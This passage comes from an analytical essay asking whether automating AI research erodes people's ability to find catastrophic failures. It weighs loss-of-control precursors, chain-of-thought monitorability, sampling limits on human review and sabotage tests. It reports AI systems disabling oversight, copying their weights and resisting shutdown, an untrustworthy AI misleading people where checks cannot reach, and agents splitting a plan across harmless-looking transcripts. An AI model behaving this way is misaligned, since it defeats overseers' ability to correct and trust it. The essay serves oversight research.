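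Even a tree with all the right branches doesn't show how worrying a precursor is. According to Lermen, AI systems have already disabled oversight mechanisms, acquired cryptocurrency and copied their weights to other servers, but only in isolation. How dangerous this is depends on whether the same system would do all three together. Suppose each happens in 1% of the runs where it is possible. If they are independent, all three will happen together in one run in a million. If a single underlying tendency causes all of them, that could rise to one run in a hundred. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases. Testers can distinguish the cases by making all three possible in the same run, but they have to suspect a connection first.

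Testers can reduce the amount of theory they need by choosing a precursor close to the catastrophe. Every route to the catastrophe includes a failure to shut the system down, so testers don't need to list the routes to test whether the system lets people shut it down. But today's system may allow shutdown because it isn't capable enough to resist, or has no reason to. To conclude anything about a more capable successor, testers need to know how its behavior will generalize from one situation to another. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of this.

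The Institute for Security and Technology takes a more hopeful view of precursors in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which proposes indicators and levels of severity, the highest of which involves "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms." The institute considers loss of control most likely to emerge gradually. If it does, people should have time to notice milder failures and learn which ones lead to worse ones. But if a system behaves well until it can succeed, people may see few precursors or none.

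### Evidence that judges may lose

A judge often needs to see the agent's reasoning to tell a misguided repair of the monitoring code from a deliberate attempt to avoid oversight. Models currently write much of this reasoning in readable text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how training and design affect the usefulness of this text for monitoring. It measures this indirectly, by how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

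Changes in design could speed this up. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with "recurrent depth," which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether designs that reason entirely in internal states will become dominant.

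These changes support the definition version but not the language version. Unreadable reasoning makes a failure harder to recognize but doesn't prevent anyone from writing the input that causes it. Some of the evidence is also available in other forms. Lermen cites an Anthropic report in which tools that read the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview detected evaluation awareness in 29% of transcripts. The model mentioned it in only about 1%, so a judge that read only the text would have missed nearly all of these cases.

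### Whether people have to hold the theory

Linking a precursor to a catastrophe requires a theory, but a person may not have to understand it. An AI system could develop the theory, use it to choose precursors, and update it as new results came in. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalization soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI." On that view, more automation might be the way to get the theory, even if people understood less of the work that produced it.

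People can sensibly rely on a theory they don't understand if they can check its predictions. Most people who use a weather forecast know little about the model behind it, but they can compare the forecast with the weather. An AI system might predict that a new model will tamper with its monitoring in 8% of runs when it is close to a deadline and in under 1% otherwise. Testers could check this without following the system's reasoning. After enough correct predictions about unfamiliar models, they would have good grounds for trusting the theory in similar cases. They could also ask several AI systems to develop theories separately, then run the tests for which the theories predict different results.

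The case for human understanding applies to predictions that nobody can compare with the result, such as those about an irreversible catastrophe. A theory could be right about every precursor that testers can observe and still be wrong about the catastrophe itself. This is particularly worrying if the theory comes from an untrustworthy AI system, which could make accurate predictions whenever people were able to check them and mislead people about the catastrophe.

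Lermen raises a related problem. Automated oversight needs a reliable and aligned overseer, and building one is an unsolved goal of alignment research. Using a machine to judge whether machines are safe therefore assumes part of what the test is meant to establish.

People might not need to trust a machine that writes a formal proof, because another program can check each step. Touzet and colleagues argue for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe, and they note that established safety-critical industries combine guarantees about unacceptable events with estimates of other risks. But specifications can be wrong, as Fonseca and colleagues found, so someone would still have to decide which events count as catastrophes and whether the specification rules them out.

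People probably don't need to understand the whole theory, but they do need to understand the outcome it is about, know which of its predictions they have checked, and choose some of the checks without help from the system they are judging. The last step, from a precursor to an irreversible catastrophe, is a problem either way, because a person's account of it is no easier to test than a machine's.

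This makes the definition version the strongest of the three, but it also changes the argument. People don't yet have a theory that connects precursors to catastrophes, so automation can't cause them to lose it. Automation could do harm by producing more capable systems before anyone, human or machine, has such a theory and a way to check it. It could also help by producing the theory sooner.

### How broader arguments about oversight fit in

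Grace and colleagues set out an argument about AI risk that resembles the incomprehension argument. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works, but developers create AI by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it does what they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms it uses. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful enough.

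This argument is about how likely failures are, not whether a search would find them, so it doesn't establish any of the three versions. It does make a missed failure more concerning in all of them. Grace and colleagues also give two counterarguments. The first is that building technology without understanding it may not be so unusual, as drug development suggests. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because researchers can count deaths in a drug trial but can't test an AI system by letting it cause a catastrophe. The second is that even if systems nobody understands are more dangerous than other technology, the danger to humanity as a whole could still be negligible.

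Lermen's argument is about the amount of work people would have to oversee. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 10^8 words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of AI researchers grows as fast as the world's computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, that share will fall to about a millionth within four years. People would have to rely on summaries, and Lermen expects them to check less carefully once the first few batches of work turn out to be fine.

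This mainly supports the version of the argument that depends on the definition of failure. A machine can still write and run tests despite the volume of output, but that volume prevents people from seeing most of what happened in them.

Even a tiny share can be a useful sample. If a typical transcript is 100,000 words long, the thousand readers could read 1,000 random transcripts a day. If they found no problems, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the day's transcripts contained a problem they would have recognized. But 0.3% of that day's ten million transcripts is still 30,000. A random sample would also be a poor way to discover a plan that several agents had split across many harmless-looking transcripts. Lermen's figures therefore give little reason to expect people to miss common failures, but much more reason to worry about rare or coordinated ones.

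Lermen also argues that automation will speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because code and mathematics have clear measures of success and properties such as honesty don't. This more directly supports the version of the incomprehension argument that depends on the definition of failure, because if researchers can't define honesty well enough to score it, they can't give a judge a complete definition of dishonesty either.

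*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether automation will weaken or improve oversight, which it defines as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The paper's central concern is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

The gap could widen if results become harder to understand, companies employ fewer researchers, or people lose the detailed knowledge they get from doing the work themselves. Faster progress could also make each decision more consequential. But the gap could narrow if automation gives researchers more time for oversight or provides better tools. AI agents leave logs and other records that human researchers don't, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that would be impractical or unacceptable with people. More capable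 systems might also make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for oversight.

Chan and colleagues include understanding in their definition of oversight, so losing understanding reduces oversight by definition. That doesn't mean more failures will go unfound, since better tools might make up for the loss. They propose 14 metrics to track what actually happens, some of which are relevant to particular versions of the incomprehension argument.

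To test the definition version of the argument, a company could instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measure how often its oversight catches the sabotage. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether oversight was getting better at recognizing sabotage, at least the kinds somebody had thought of. The company could also compare how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects at different levels of oversight. If closely reviewed work had just as many defects as unreviewed work of similar difficulty, human review would be doing little to reduce them.

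The most relevant metric for the prior version compares teams of people and AI systems with AI systems working alone. Chan and colleagues propose it for research tasks in general, but a company could apply it to failure search. If the mixed teams found more serious failures, people would still be contributing something. The company would then have to check whether they contributed by understanding the system or simply by having different ideas.

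The table sets out what each version of the incomprehension argument needs and how someone could test it.

| Version | Extra premise it needs | What would defeat it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Testers can't write to some channel, or don't know that it exists | Access to every channel and a record of everything that reaches the system | Programs can write any text, and researchers have replaced the caches that agents exchange |
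| Prior | Human understanding is what would direct the search to the failure | Searches without expert guidance that find the same serious failures as searches with it | Machines can exploit structure that nobody has explained to them, but most seeds come from people and models learn from human text |
| Definition | Linking precursors to a catastrophe takes a theory that neither people nor trustworthy machines have | A theory that predicts which precursors lead to worse failures in new systems, with a way to check it that doesn't rely on the system under test | Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, and models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence, but tools that read internal states can recover some of what the text leaves out |
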